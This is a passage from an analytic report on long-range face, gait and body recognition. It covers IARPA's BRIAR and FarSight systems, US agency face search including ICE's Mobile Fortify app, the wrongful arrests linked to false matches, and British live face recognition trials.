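The first stage finds and follows people. One detector looks for bodies and faces and pairs them up. It sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so a second detector has to confirm each body. A tracker then links the detections from frame to frame. Trackers often confuse two people who cross paths, or lose someone who walks out of view and returns. To correct this, FarSight stores each person's appearance and compares every new detection with the stored appearances. A detection that resembles none of them starts a new track.

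The second stage tries to undo the effect of turbulent air, which shifts and blurs different parts of the face from moment to moment. The team simulated turbulence on clean video and trained a network to recover the original from several damaged frames. Such a network can invent plausible details that belong to nobody or to somebody else. The team therefore trained it to satisfy two demands together, to restore the picture and to keep the face recognisable to the recognition software:

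*L* = *λL*₁ + *L*₂.

*L*₁ measures how much the restored picture differs from the one produced by an earlier, fixed version of the network, and *L*₂ measures errors in recognising the person. Training reduces their sum, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A small classifier first checks each video and skips restoration where it would probably do harm.

The restoration stage was complex but improved accuracy only slightly. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, using faces alone, it lowered the miss rate from 52.4% to 49.9% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The share of searches that placed the right person in the first 20 results hardly changed.

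In the third stage, separate networks turn the face, gait and body shape into lists of numbers. The face network divides the picture into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. Ordinary networks of this kind use each patch's position in the picture, but FarSight also uses its position relative to the eyes, nose and mouth, so it is less affected by faces that are off centre or badly aligned.

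Older gait software reduced a walking person to an outline or a stick figure. FarSight instead starts with the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that Meta released. One part of FarSight removes the background, another keeps the form of the body, and a third smooths away fine texture, such as the pattern on a shirt, leaving something like a moving skeleton. The software combines the body and skeleton features to describe how the person walks.

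For body shape, the team used CLIP, an OpenAI network that links pictures with words, to label training pictures using 16 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as muscular or slender and long or short in the torso. They trained the body network to match these labels and three-dimensional models of human bodies, so that it relies more on a person's build and less on clothes.

The last stage combines the scores. A distant face may be useless while the walk is clear, or the reverse, so fixed weights would often be wrong. FarSight estimates the quality of the face as a number *w* between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the final score is

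*s* = *w* · *s*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *s*₂,

where *s*₁ comes from a part of the software that has learned to rely on the face, and *s*₂ from a part that relies on the other cues. With a sharp face, *w* is close to 1 and the face decides. In the earlier test, this method missed 42.9% of people, against 49.1% for a simpler way of combining the scores.

FarSight's template takes up about 41 kilobytes per person, most of it for gait. The system processes about seven frames of high-definition video a second, or about three of 4K, several times slower than most cameras record. That is fast enough for investigators searching recordings, but processing a live drone feed would require more computers or skipping frames.

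Like Maryland's Janus software, FarSight depends heavily on public work, which supplied its detectors, its tracker and the networks behind its gait and body stages. BRIAR supplied training recordings of 3,194 people, many of them filmed by the contractors. The team also trained the face network on WebFace12M, a public set of faces collected from the web, so the consent of the BRIAR volunteers covered only part of the training data.

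### FarSight's results

Liu and colleagues tested the full system on distant, elevated and drone footage of 424 people, using simple galleries of about 880 people each. The table shows miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Cue | Miss rate, face visible | Miss rate, face not usable | Right person in first 20, face visible | Right person in first 20, face not usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 42.9% |
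| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| All three | 44.9% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

Used as an automatic alarm, the system missed nearly half of the people in the gallery when their faces were visible and more than two-thirds when they were not. Its first version, two years earlier, had missed 79.2% and 91.1%, respectively.

Gait recognition was better at narrowing a search than at identifying someone. It put the right person among the first 20 more than nine times in ten, compared with about one in forty for a random list. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, it missed three-quarters of people, because many strangers walk in a similar way. A list of 20 could help an investigator who has other evidence, such as a phone record or a witness. Without such evidence the list is hard to check, since a reviewer can compare two faces by eye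 but will find it much harder to compare two walks.

NIST measured a lower miss rate for FarSight, 32% at the same false alarm rate. The miss rate was 54% for a rival BRIAR system from Systems & Technology Research, and 53% and 66% for two commercial systems. Liu and colleagues published these figures, which come from the blended galleries, with one frontal photograph for each person.

The comparison that gave FarSight a lead of more than 20 points probably favoured the BRIAR teams over the companies. Both BRIAR teams had trained on footage that Oak Ridge had collected for the programme with similar cameras and activities, and there is no sign that the companies had. The 32% also cannot be compared directly with the 44.9% from the university's own test, because the blended galleries were smaller and their mugshot-like pictures made faces easier to match. NIST's evaluation leaves out gait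 and body shape, so the result may reflect FarSight's face software alone.

All of these galleries were small. NIST's averaged 559 people, and none of those in FarSight's main tests reached 900. By the formula in the first section, a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate among 559 people would give about 16% among 10,000 and about 83% among 100,000. Keeping the rate at 1% would require a stricter threshold, which would cause more misses. None of the published results therefore supports the idea that BRIAR software could identify a stranger in drone footage by searching a national database.

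Supporters can argue that protecting a base or an embassy doesn't require a national database, since a guard there might have a list of a few hundred known attackers, about the size of the test galleries. But Grother and colleagues estimated that a camera at a transport hub sees about 10,000 people a day who are not on the watchlist. At a false alarm rate of 1%, each camera would produce 100 false alerts a day. A remote outpost that few people approach would have far fewer, so BRIAR's current accuracy would be most useful there.

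### Distance, weather and angle

NIST's 2024 evaluation separately tested recognition at long distances, using long lenses, a gallery of 48,000 people and a false alarm rate of 1%. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence, but that accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The people in this test were cooperating, so 300 metres is close to a best case. The useful range would be shorter for someone who looks away or walks with their head down. The half-mile figure in the Janus papers, about 800 metres, is well within the range where NIST still found poor results years later.

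In *From Data to Insights* (2024), Oak Ridge researchers studied why BRIAR systems fail. They fitted a model that uses filming conditions to predict the systems' scores on thousands of clips. Image resolution and distance from the camera predicted accuracy best.

When the threshold is set so that the software accepts half of all true matches, the model predicts about one false match in 10 million comparisons for a close camera at eye level and a head more than 90 pixels high. For a camera more than 550 metres away and a head under 30 pixels high, it predicts about one in 1,500. At that rate, with a gallery of 1,000 people, roughly half of all strangers would set off a false alarm, and the system would still miss half of the people it was meant to find.

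Weather mattered less than one might expect, but very strong sunlight made false matches almost ten times as likely, probably because of hard shadows. Wind and temperature had smaller effects. Turbulence had no clear effect, but the team could measure it near only a few cameras, and some of its effect may have been counted as an effect of distance.

Recognition was only slightly worse from cameras on masts than from cameras on the ground. Results from drones varied widely because small quadcopters flew low with good cameras, while larger aircraft flew much higher, often with older equipment. The comparison was between types of camera position, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a steep viewing angle.

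The small benefit of FarSight's restoration stage and NIST's result at 300 metres both fit the Oak Ridge finding. The main obstacle seems to be too few pixels on the face, followed by turbulence. If so, a longer lens or a closer drone would often help more than better software, and an agency could buy the equipment without waiting for research. One of Oak Ridge's BRIAR researchers also invented a prototype rifle-like camera for long-range face recognition, meant for soldiers with marksmanship training.

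### After BRIAR

The 48-month BRIAR programme ended in November 2025. IARPA's web page on it mentions no results, no successor and no agency that has started using the software. Michigan State's system has features that would make a transfer easier, including a standard interface through which other software can send it video, but these don't show that anyone has received it. The team also trained a version only on data available to outside researchers, though that version's test gallery held just 220 people.

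No published source documents BRIAR software in operational use, at a border or anywhere else. This is weak evidence that nobody uses it, because intelligence agencies rarely disclose their tools.

In 2024 IARPA invited proposals for another 48-month programme, Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors (Video LINCS). It addresses the related problem of re-identification, which means recognising the same person in different videos without necessarily knowing who it is. The software needs no gallery. It should also work out where each person was and place the movements on a common map, so that analysts can look for unusual patterns and threats.

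According to IARPA's *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors*, the software would first link videos from cameras with similar views and known positions. In the second phase, it would link different kinds of footage, such as video from a drone and from a security camera on the ground. In the last phase, it would have to follow any kind of object, given only the cameras' approximate positions. The testers include NIST and Oak Ridge, which were also testers for BRIAR.

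IARPA's *LINCing People, Vehicles, and Objects in Time and Place* (2024) presents the programme as a way to help analysts who have more video than they can watch, and gives the example of investigators reconstructing a shooting from many cameras. The programme's manager, Reuven Meth, was confident of putting the tool "into the hands of our IC partners", meaning the intelligence agencies. According to Biometric Update's *Soft biometrics experts wanted on teams tabling proposals for IARPA video re-ID system*, IARPA also sought experts in soft biometrics, which are traits such as age or weight that describe a person without identifying them.

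Re-identification can threaten privacy even when it doesn't use names. A path across a city reveals where somebody lives, works and worships, and one clear view of the face anywhere along it could attach a name to the whole path. Face recognition fails in most distant or steep views, but combined with re-identification it would need only one good view. Unlike face identification, re-identification could let investigators follow one suspect through a station without searching everyone else's face against a database.

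Video LINCS is still research, and IARPA calls it high-risk. If it runs for the planned 48 months, it will not finish before 2028. In April 2026, IARPA released five new AI research efforts under its Emerging Technology Accelerator, a framework set up to deliver new tools to intelligence agencies faster (IARPA, 2026). If later work on recognising people takes the same route, outsiders will have less time to examine it before agencies begin to use it.

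## Face identification by United States agencies, 2010–2026

While IARPA paid for research on distant and partly hidden faces, federal agencies and police forces were using face search on much easier pictures. In 2010 a typical search compared a suspect's photograph with a collection of mugshots. By 2026 immigration officers were using phones to photograph strangers in the street and search government records for a match.

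### The FBI's face search unit

In 2011 the FBI set up a unit called Facial Analysis, Comparison, and Evaluation (FACE) Services. When an agent has a picture of an unknown person, the unit's staff search the FBI's own photographs and those of other agencies. An examiner then compares the candidates by eye and sends the agent the closest one or two, if any are close enough. Under FBI policy, these are leads that the agent has to confirm with other evidence.

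The FBI's own collection held about 30 million photographs in 2016, most of them mugshots. Agreements with other agencies gave the bureau access to many more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the total at 411 million photographs in 2016 and at more than 641 million in 2019. These included visa and passport pictures from the State Department and, by 2019, driving licence photographs from 21 states.

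Most people in the licence and passport collections were photographed so they could drive or travel, and the FBI later searched those photographs for suspects. Critics call this function creep, the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. Supporters can answer that police have long been able to look up driving licences, and that a robber with no criminal record would not appear in a search of mugshots.

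GAO also criticised the FBI's testing. Before relying on the software, the FBI had checked only how often a list of 50 candidates included the right person, which was 86% of the time. It had not tested shorter lists, although police could ask for as few as two names, and it had not measured how often a search returned the wrong people. FBI officials replied that a list of leads cannot contain a false positive, but that is true only if everyone who receives the list treats the names as leads. The FBI later replaced the software and told Congress in 2019 that the new version ranked the right person first more than 99% of the time. Both figures covered only people who were in the gallery.

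### What GAO's auditors found

In 2021 GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, and 20 of them owned or used face recognition. Fourteen had used state, city or company systems in criminal investigations, and 13 of those agencies did not track which systems their staff were using. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used no outside system, then polled them and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches. Six agencies had searched for people in images of the unrest and protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020.

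Two years later, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security that had used commercial or non-profit search services. All seven had started without requiring training. Staff at the six agencies that had kept usable records ran about 60,000 searches before any training requirement applied. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed the training. FBI officials had told colleagues that the course was mandatory, but in practice the FBI only recommended it.

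Training matters because the human reviewer is the main safeguard in a search that always returns candidates. GAO counted the 60,000 searches but not their results, so its figure doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers made.

By January 2026, the agencies had carried out seven of GAO's ten recommendations. In December 2023, the FBI made training compulsory and the Department of Justice issued an interim policy on face recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began to check that only trained investigators held accounts. The three still open concern privacy paperwork, two at the Department of Justice and one at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

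The closed recommendations make DHS in particular look better than its later conduct warrants. GAO closed one of them because the department had reviewed its agencies' privacy compliance in April 2024. According to a WIRED investigation summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which logs changes in federal immigration policy, DHS later dismantled its central privacy reviews and removed its department-wide limits on face recognition. ICE's phone application came after those changes.

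### Clearview AI and its scraped photographs

The agencies in GAO's 2023 audit were buying access to galleries assembled by private organizations. The best known belongs to Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017. Its software copies photographs of people from public web pages, including social media, makes a template of each face and stores the page's address. An investigator who uploads a probe gets back similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared, which often include a name. The collection held about 3 billion images when the New York Times revealed it in 2020, and the company later claimed more than 50 billion.

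A collection like this can hold many pictures of one person at different ages and angles, so a difficult probe image has a better chance of resembling one of them. It also contains far more lookalikes than a mugshot file, and the people in it have usually not been told they are there.

Clearview's federal customers include the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates child exploitation and smuggling. ICE signed a new contract with Clearview in September 2025 for cases of child exploitation and assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection let its access to two face search services lapse in 2023 and told its staff to stop using them. In February 2026, however, it bought a year's access to Clearview for its intelligence and targeting staff.

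In September 2026, Clearview AI had a prototype that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*. This would save an investigator hours of work when the match is right, but a wrong match would produce a detailed file on a stranger and the stranger's friends. Detail also tends to make a weak match look strong.

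### How a Mobile Fortify scan travels

Mobile Fortify is a phone application that CBP developed and ICE officers have used since 20 May 2025. It became public a month later, when the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked email that told ICE staff to use it on people they could not identify.

The officer photographs a person's face with the phone, which sends the picture to CBP. There the Traveler Verification Service, a system built to check passengers at the border, turns the picture into a template and searches for a match. If it finds one, the officer's screen can show a name, date of birth, immigration file number, family relationships, and possible citizenship or visa overstay, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints with the phone for a second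 search of DHS's main database of fingerprints and other biometric records. The application can also read the text on identity documents.

CBP stores every picture taken with ICE's face recognition app, matched or not, for 15 years in its Automated Targeting System, which it uses to assess travellers. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported that this includes pictures of US citizens. CBP also keeps the location of each scan. ICE's privacy staff recorded that people get no chance to refuse. At airports, CBP lets citizens ask for a manual document check instead and deletes their pictures within 12 hours.

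DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists NEC as the vendor of the face-matching software that CBP uses, and adds that ICE uses the software through CBP and has no contract with NEC for it. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* pointed out that the same CBP systems that process street scans also check travellers at ports of entry.

The size of the gallery is less clear. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) reported that the government databases behind the application hold more than 1.2 billion face images, though a single search probably covers only part of them. A government document on a related application for local police cites more than 250 million records. Many people appear more than once, so neither number is a count of individuals.

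### How accurate Mobile Fortify is

There is no public miss rate or false alarm rate for Mobile Fortify in the field. In the January 2026 inventory, DHS stated that ICE had not tested or evaluated the matching models. DHS marked testing before deployment as "in-progress" eight months after officers began using the application. It gave the same status to the impact assessment, the independent review and the appeal process.

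NEC's software is among the best in the world on good portraits, and officers' phone pictures are often close to that quality. The pictures are worse when people turn away because they object to a scan, or when officers photograph them in cars or in the dark.

Searching a gallery adds a difficulty that a better picture does not remove. The table uses the formula from the first section to show, for four galleries, how low the error rate per comparison must be to keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% when searching for someone who is not in the gallery.

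| Gallery | Faces or records | False match rate needed per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers on one flight | 300 | 1 in 30,000 |
| TACIDS, the earlier police phone system | 1.4 million | 1 in 140 million |
| FBI's own photographs, 2016 | 30 million | 1 in 3 billion |
| DHS and visa records for local police scans | 250 million | 1 in 25 billion |

At an airport, the Traveler Verification Service usually compares a passenger with photographs of the people booked on the same flight, but in the street it has to pick one face out of hundreds of millions. Some products adjust their scores to limit false alarms in large galleries, so the last row may overstate the difficulty for NEC's software. Even so, good performance at the boarding gate is weak evidence of how well the service works in the street.

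WIRED's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* noted that DHS describes Mobile Fortify as a way to "determine or verify" identity, although the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. The DHS wording also blurs the difference between identification and verification. Mobile Fortify runs an identification search, so its result is only a candidate match.

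By one estimate in February 2026, officers had used the application more than 100,000 times. An ICE official later put the figure above 200,000. If a fifth of those 200,000 scans were of people with no photograph in the gallery, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 40 wrong names, and a rate of 1% would have produced 400. The real numbers could be higher or lower.

404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that Mobile Fortify gave two different wrong names for a woman whom officers had detained in Oregon. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* dates the case to around October 2025. One case doesn't establish an error rate, but it contradicts ICE's statement to lawmakers that a match is a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate.

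A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) objected to that policy. The groups wrote that they knew of no other American law enforcement agency that treats a face match as final, and that even CBP, which built Mobile Fortify, does not. They also cited a US citizen whom ICE had wrongly judged deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity". The FBI's unit has an examiner review the software's results before they reach an agent, whereas an officer using Mobile Fortify reads the result alone and decides during the stop.

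### Minnesota and the photographing of observers

In early 2026 many of the complaints came from Minnesota, where DHS was running a large immigration operation in and around Minneapolis. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reported that residents there and in Maine who watched ICE at work said officers photographed their faces and license plates, and often knew their names and addresses. Officers could have found the names and addresses from the license plates, so these accounts don't prove that they came from a face search.

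Bloomberg reported in February that agents were using DHS image databases while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. In June the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that the department had used face recognition on protesters. The department had found that some people at protests outside a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, had also been at protests in Oregon.

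The administration denies that it keeps a database of protesters, although some agents have told observers that their pictures would go into a database for "domestic terrorists". CBP keeps each Mobile Fortify picture for 15 years with the place where the officer took it, so the government has a searchable record of people scanned at protests, whether or not it calls any file a protester database. Mullin's example, as NPR reported it, concerned people who were present at two demonstrations, though officials may have good reason to look for someone who assaulted an officer at both.

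### A version for local police

In June 2026 a DHS privacy document showed that ICE planned to give local police a similar tool, the ICE Task Force Module, also developed by CBP. It would be for officers whose forces have joined the 287(g) programme, named after the section of immigration law that lets local police carry out some immigration duties under ICE's direction. Officers working under the programme's Task Force Model can make immigration arrests during ordinary patrols.

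An officer would photograph a person's face, and CBP would compare it with the 250 million records. The officer would then receive either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for requesting more information from ICE. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reported that the person scanned would receive no notice under the document, and that ICE's privacy office approved it for three years. The office conceded that officers would not know people's citizenship before scanning them and might scan US citizens. As with Mobile Fortify, CBP would keep every picture for 15 years.

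The short reply protects privacy in one respect, since a deputy would not see a stranger's date of birth or family. But an officer who sees only a code, instead of a name and a photograph, cannot notice that a match is absurd and has to rely on whoever answers at ICE.

Estimates of the number of forces that could receive the application vary. FWD.us (2026), an immigration advocacy group, counted 1,372 agreements with 1,169 agencies on 26 January 2026, up from 135 agreements a year earlier. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* gave a figure of 1,220 agencies in 32 states and two territories by June. NPR reported about 1,300 agencies under the Task Force Model alone, but this may be a count of agreements, since one agency can sign more than one.

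It is also uncertain whether police are using the tool. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025 but describes the project as still in development. In November 2025 CBP released an app called Mobile Identify for the same officers, and it disappeared from Google's store soon afterwards. 404 Media believes the two are the same product. DHS would not tell NPR how officers use it. The document is therefore good evidence that the software was planned and finished, but only weak evidence that police routinely use it.

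Clare Garvie, of New York University's Policing Project, asked whether an officer would need some suspicion before scanning someone, or could photograph passers-by in the hope of finding someone to deport. The software would work either way, so the answer depends on ICE's rules for its officers and on whether anyone audits the scans.

### Walking through the border at Progreso

CBP has a stronger legal basis at the border itself, where travellers expect to prove who they are. In the 1990s, Congress asked for a system to record foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. CBP can do this with face recognition at airports because airlines send it passenger lists, from which it builds a small gallery of photos. It has no such list for people who cross a land border on foot.

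In October 2026 CBP was testing face recognition to record people leaving the United States on foot. Kimery (2026), in *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*, reported that the trial, on live pedestrian traffic at the Progreso crossing on the Rio Grande in Texas, used systems from NEC, Paravision and AiFi, a company better known for cameras in shops without checkouts.

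The trial comes closer to unconstrained recognition than any other American use in this section, because its cameras must capture the faces of people who don't stop and who may be in a group or wearing hats. The nearest published test is NIST's boarding gate test, in which the best software missed almost nobody in 2024. Like a boarding gate, a crossing has the advantage of being a narrow passage where the agency chooses the cameras and the lighting.

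If the software fails to identify a visitor who is leaving the country, CBP may have no record of the departure, and the visitor could later appear to have overstayed. Mobile Fortify shows officers possible overstays, among other information. Border staff can correct the record if the traveller has a stamp or ticket, but an officer in the street may not wait for the traveller to produce one.

### Joining the records together

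A face match is more consequential when it leads to other records about the person. In February 2026 WIRED reported that DHS wanted a single search engine for the faces, fingerprints and iris scans held by all its agencies. Because templates from different developers are incompatible, DHS would have to rebuild old records with a new algorithm or write software to translate between systems.

Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE had 12 AI applications in use and was linking the records of its investigators and deportation officers. ICE also plans a network of analysts, costing more than $100 million, to connect its field offices with the national centres that answer identity queries (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*). The network could give officers the second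 opinion that Mobile Fortify lacks, but it could equally speed up searches without slowing any arrest.

CBP can use ICE's file on a person when screening them at the border, according to court papers from a lawsuit over an ICE observer in Maine, described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). Palantir builds ICE's case management software. Someone who watches an arrest could therefore be questioned when they return from a trip abroad and have no way of knowing why.

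### Wrongful arrests

The best-documented harms come from local police, who have used face search longer than ICE has and whose mistakes reach the courts. ACLU of Maryland counts 14 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match. The fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for crimes in Maryland. Her case began in June 2021, when she accompanied a daughter on a food delivery to a military base, according to ACLU of Georgia. Both ACLU branches say the Maryland police did not tell the court about the face search when they asked for an arrest warrant.

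Other cases are similar. In February 2023 six Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, at her home for a carjacking. Her lawsuit was the third of its kind by a Black Michigan resident (Fortune, 2023). Randal Quran Reid's lawsuit concerns handbags worth more than $8,000, bought near New Orleans with a stolen card. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2023), the detective sought a warrant based solely on a face match from surveillance video. More recently, a woman named Lipps lost her home, car and pet while in detention (Tech Newsday, *Woman jailed after facial recognition links her to crimes she didn't commit*).

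Human review often fails in these cases because a search returns the person in the gallery who looks most like the culprit. A witness shown that photograph may well pick it out because of the same resemblance. The police then have two pieces of evidence that look independent, although the search led to the identification. An alibi or a phone record would provide an independent check, as would asking whether the suspect fits the description, for example when she is heavily pregnant.

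Fourteen cases in about a decade is a small number compared with the searches police have run, of which the FBI's unit alone had logged more than 390,000 by 2019. But the fourteen include only people who learned that a face search was involved and made it public. If police leave the search out of a warrant application, the defendant may never find out about it. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail would not be counted either. Fourteen is therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

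Immigration cases are even harder to count because people in detention have no right to a government-funded lawyer, and some leave the country before anyone checks the match.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Most of the people in the known wrongful arrests are Black, which raises the question of whether the software is partly to blame. In 2019 NIST published the largest study of demographic differences in face recognition accuracy, covering 189 algorithms and about 18 million images. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of American mugshots, Black women had the highest false match rates. Differences in the rate of missed matches were much smaller and depended more on image quality.

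In searches, developers can largely remove the gap in false alarms between groups. NIST found no detectable gap in several algorithms, including NEC's. This is the best technical argument for CBP's choice of NEC. But NIST used good portraits, in which dark faces are properly exposed, and DHS has not said how the version used in Mobile Fortify performs on pictures taken outdoors.

Even software with equal error rates would harm one group more than others if officers scanned that group more. The State of Illinois alleges that most of the people federal agents have arrested without warrants in Chicago are Latino. If the same is true of the people they scan, most of the people such software misidentified would be Latino. Police searches of mugshot galleries also put Black Americans at greater risk of a false match, because they are overrepresented in those galleries.

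### The agencies' case

Investigators argue that face search gives them a lead, though an imperfect one, when they have no other. A camera may have recorded a robber whom no witness knew, or a picture of an abused child may be the only clue to the child's identity. Detectives can also spend weeks checking a name before arresting anyone.

The agencies also point to identity fraud. People apply for visas under several names or travel on a relative's passport, and a border officer comparing a face with a small photograph will miss some of them. CBP credits face comparison with stopping more than 2,000 impostors at the border, out of several hundred million travellers. Visa staff use face recognition to find applicants who have applied before under another name.

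DHS makes a different argument for Mobile Fortify in its inventory entry, citing faster identification in the field, where officers would otherwise have to consult several separate systems. The entry also lists victim protection among the uses. Quick identification can also benefit the person stopped, since a citizen without papers might go free in a minute instead of waiting in a van while somebody checks. DHS told NPR that ICE uses technology to investigate crime while "respecting civil liberties and privacy interests".

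That benefit depends on the software being right, and on officers believing other evidence when the software is wrong. ICE's position is that a match outweighs a birth certificate, which removes the benefit for the citizens who most need the check. DHS has the pictures, times and places of more than 200,000 scans, and could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how many led to a release, an arrest or a mistaken identity.

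The agencies' safeguards are at least developing. The White House budget office told agencies to put testing, training, monitoring and appeals in place for their high-impact AI systems by 3 April 2026 or stop using them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that DHS had generally filled in the missing entries in its inventory by July. The department had also returned ICE's number plate reader to pilot status, which exempts it from most of the requirements, and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. Completed entries show that an office has done its paperwork, but they are weaker evidence that an officer in the street will doubt a match.

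### Cases in the courts

Detroit has accepted the strictest limits so far. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. The accompanying agreement, which binds only Detroit's police, bars officers from arresting anyone based on a face search alone and from going straight from a search to a photo line-up. The second rule addresses the false confirmation described above.

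People whose pictures Clearview had collected sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that would have given them a share of the company's value instead of cash, but a court rejected the deal in 2026 and reopened the case. If the plaintiffs win, the cost could threaten Clearview, which federal investigators now rely on.

The main challenge to Mobile Fortify began on 12 January 2026, when Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, ICE and CBP over the enforcement operation in the city. They argued that indiscriminate scanning overrides the state's biometric data protections, makes public programmes harder to run and exceeds what Congress has authorised (State of Illinois, 2026). Biometric Update noted that the plaintiffs contrast the application with the border system it grew out of, which went through years of pilots and privacy review before CBP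 used it widely.

In March the government asked the court to dismiss the suit, after saying it would contest both the court's jurisdiction and the legal basis of the claims. Judge Sara Ellis set 30 July for a ruling on the request, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the case as ongoing. The suit challenges warrantless arrests and the use of tear gas as well as the scans, so the judge could decide most of it without settling whether an officer may scan a stranger's face.

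## Face identification by other governments, 2015–2026

American agencies usually search for one unknown person at a time. Police in Britain, China and Russia also point cameras at crowds and compare every passing face with a watch list. In 2025 Hungary passed a law that lets its police identify people who attend banned demonstrations. Britain publishes far more about its errors than any of the others.

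### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. South Wales Police started in 2017. Both forces bought NeoFace from NEC, which also supplies US border officers. IARPA had paid for new software, but British public money went mainly into buying, running and testing a commercial product.

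Officers usually park a van with cameras on its roof in a busy street and put up signs. The Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match the watch list. After an alert, officers on the street compare the faces and decide whether to stop the person.

Around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. By 2025 the force had spent more than £3.5 million on over 150 deployments, which led to 93 arrests, as Peskett (2025) reported for the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru. That is about £38,000 per arrest. Annual costs fell from £1.1 million in 2017 to just over £188,000 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*.

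### The National Physical Laboratory's test

In 2021 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, gave the Met money to test NeoFace. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test for both forces during five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff.

The laboratory sent its own participants through the crowds. Staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge at every pass, so the testers knew who had walked past the cameras and when. The participants were not on the police watch lists. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it against a gallery of 178,000 other people's faces, with equal numbers from each demographic group. To measure misses, it added the participants' photographs to the gallery.

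*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported results from about 4,000 passes. The table gives the results for one set of camera settings.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Participants falsely matched | Black participants among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 33 | 22 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 15 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 6 | 4 |
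| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 21% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At the supplier's default threshold of 0.60, looser rules for detecting faces reduced the miss rate to 11%. Mansfield estimated that a watch list of 10,000 would produce about one false alarm per 6,000 passers-by at this setting. An older version of NeoFace had produced one per 1,000 with a much shorter list.

The Metropolitan Police typically uses a threshold of 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. In the test, the software raised no false alarms at that threshold but missed about one pass in five. It probably misses more in ordinary use, because the laboratory asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

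At low thresholds the software falsely matched Black participants far more often than others. They made 29% of the passes but were two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 and above, where the differences were no longer statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, replied that the study confirmed race and sex biases and showed only that police could choose settings to reduce them. Both statements fit the data. Only six people, none of them white, were falsely matched at 0.60, which is too few to show whether the gap had closed.

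The software also recognised Black women less often, on 83% of passes compared with 90% for everyone else, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people.

The laboratory also tested still photographs, including pictures taken on a police phone. Every search ranked the right person first among about 178,000, though the pictures were fairly good and everyone searched for was in the gallery.

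### What the Met's records show

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces, South West Londoner reported. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 295 deployments from 6 January to 16 October, totalling about 4.6 million faces scanned, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests, with 17 confirmed false alerts.

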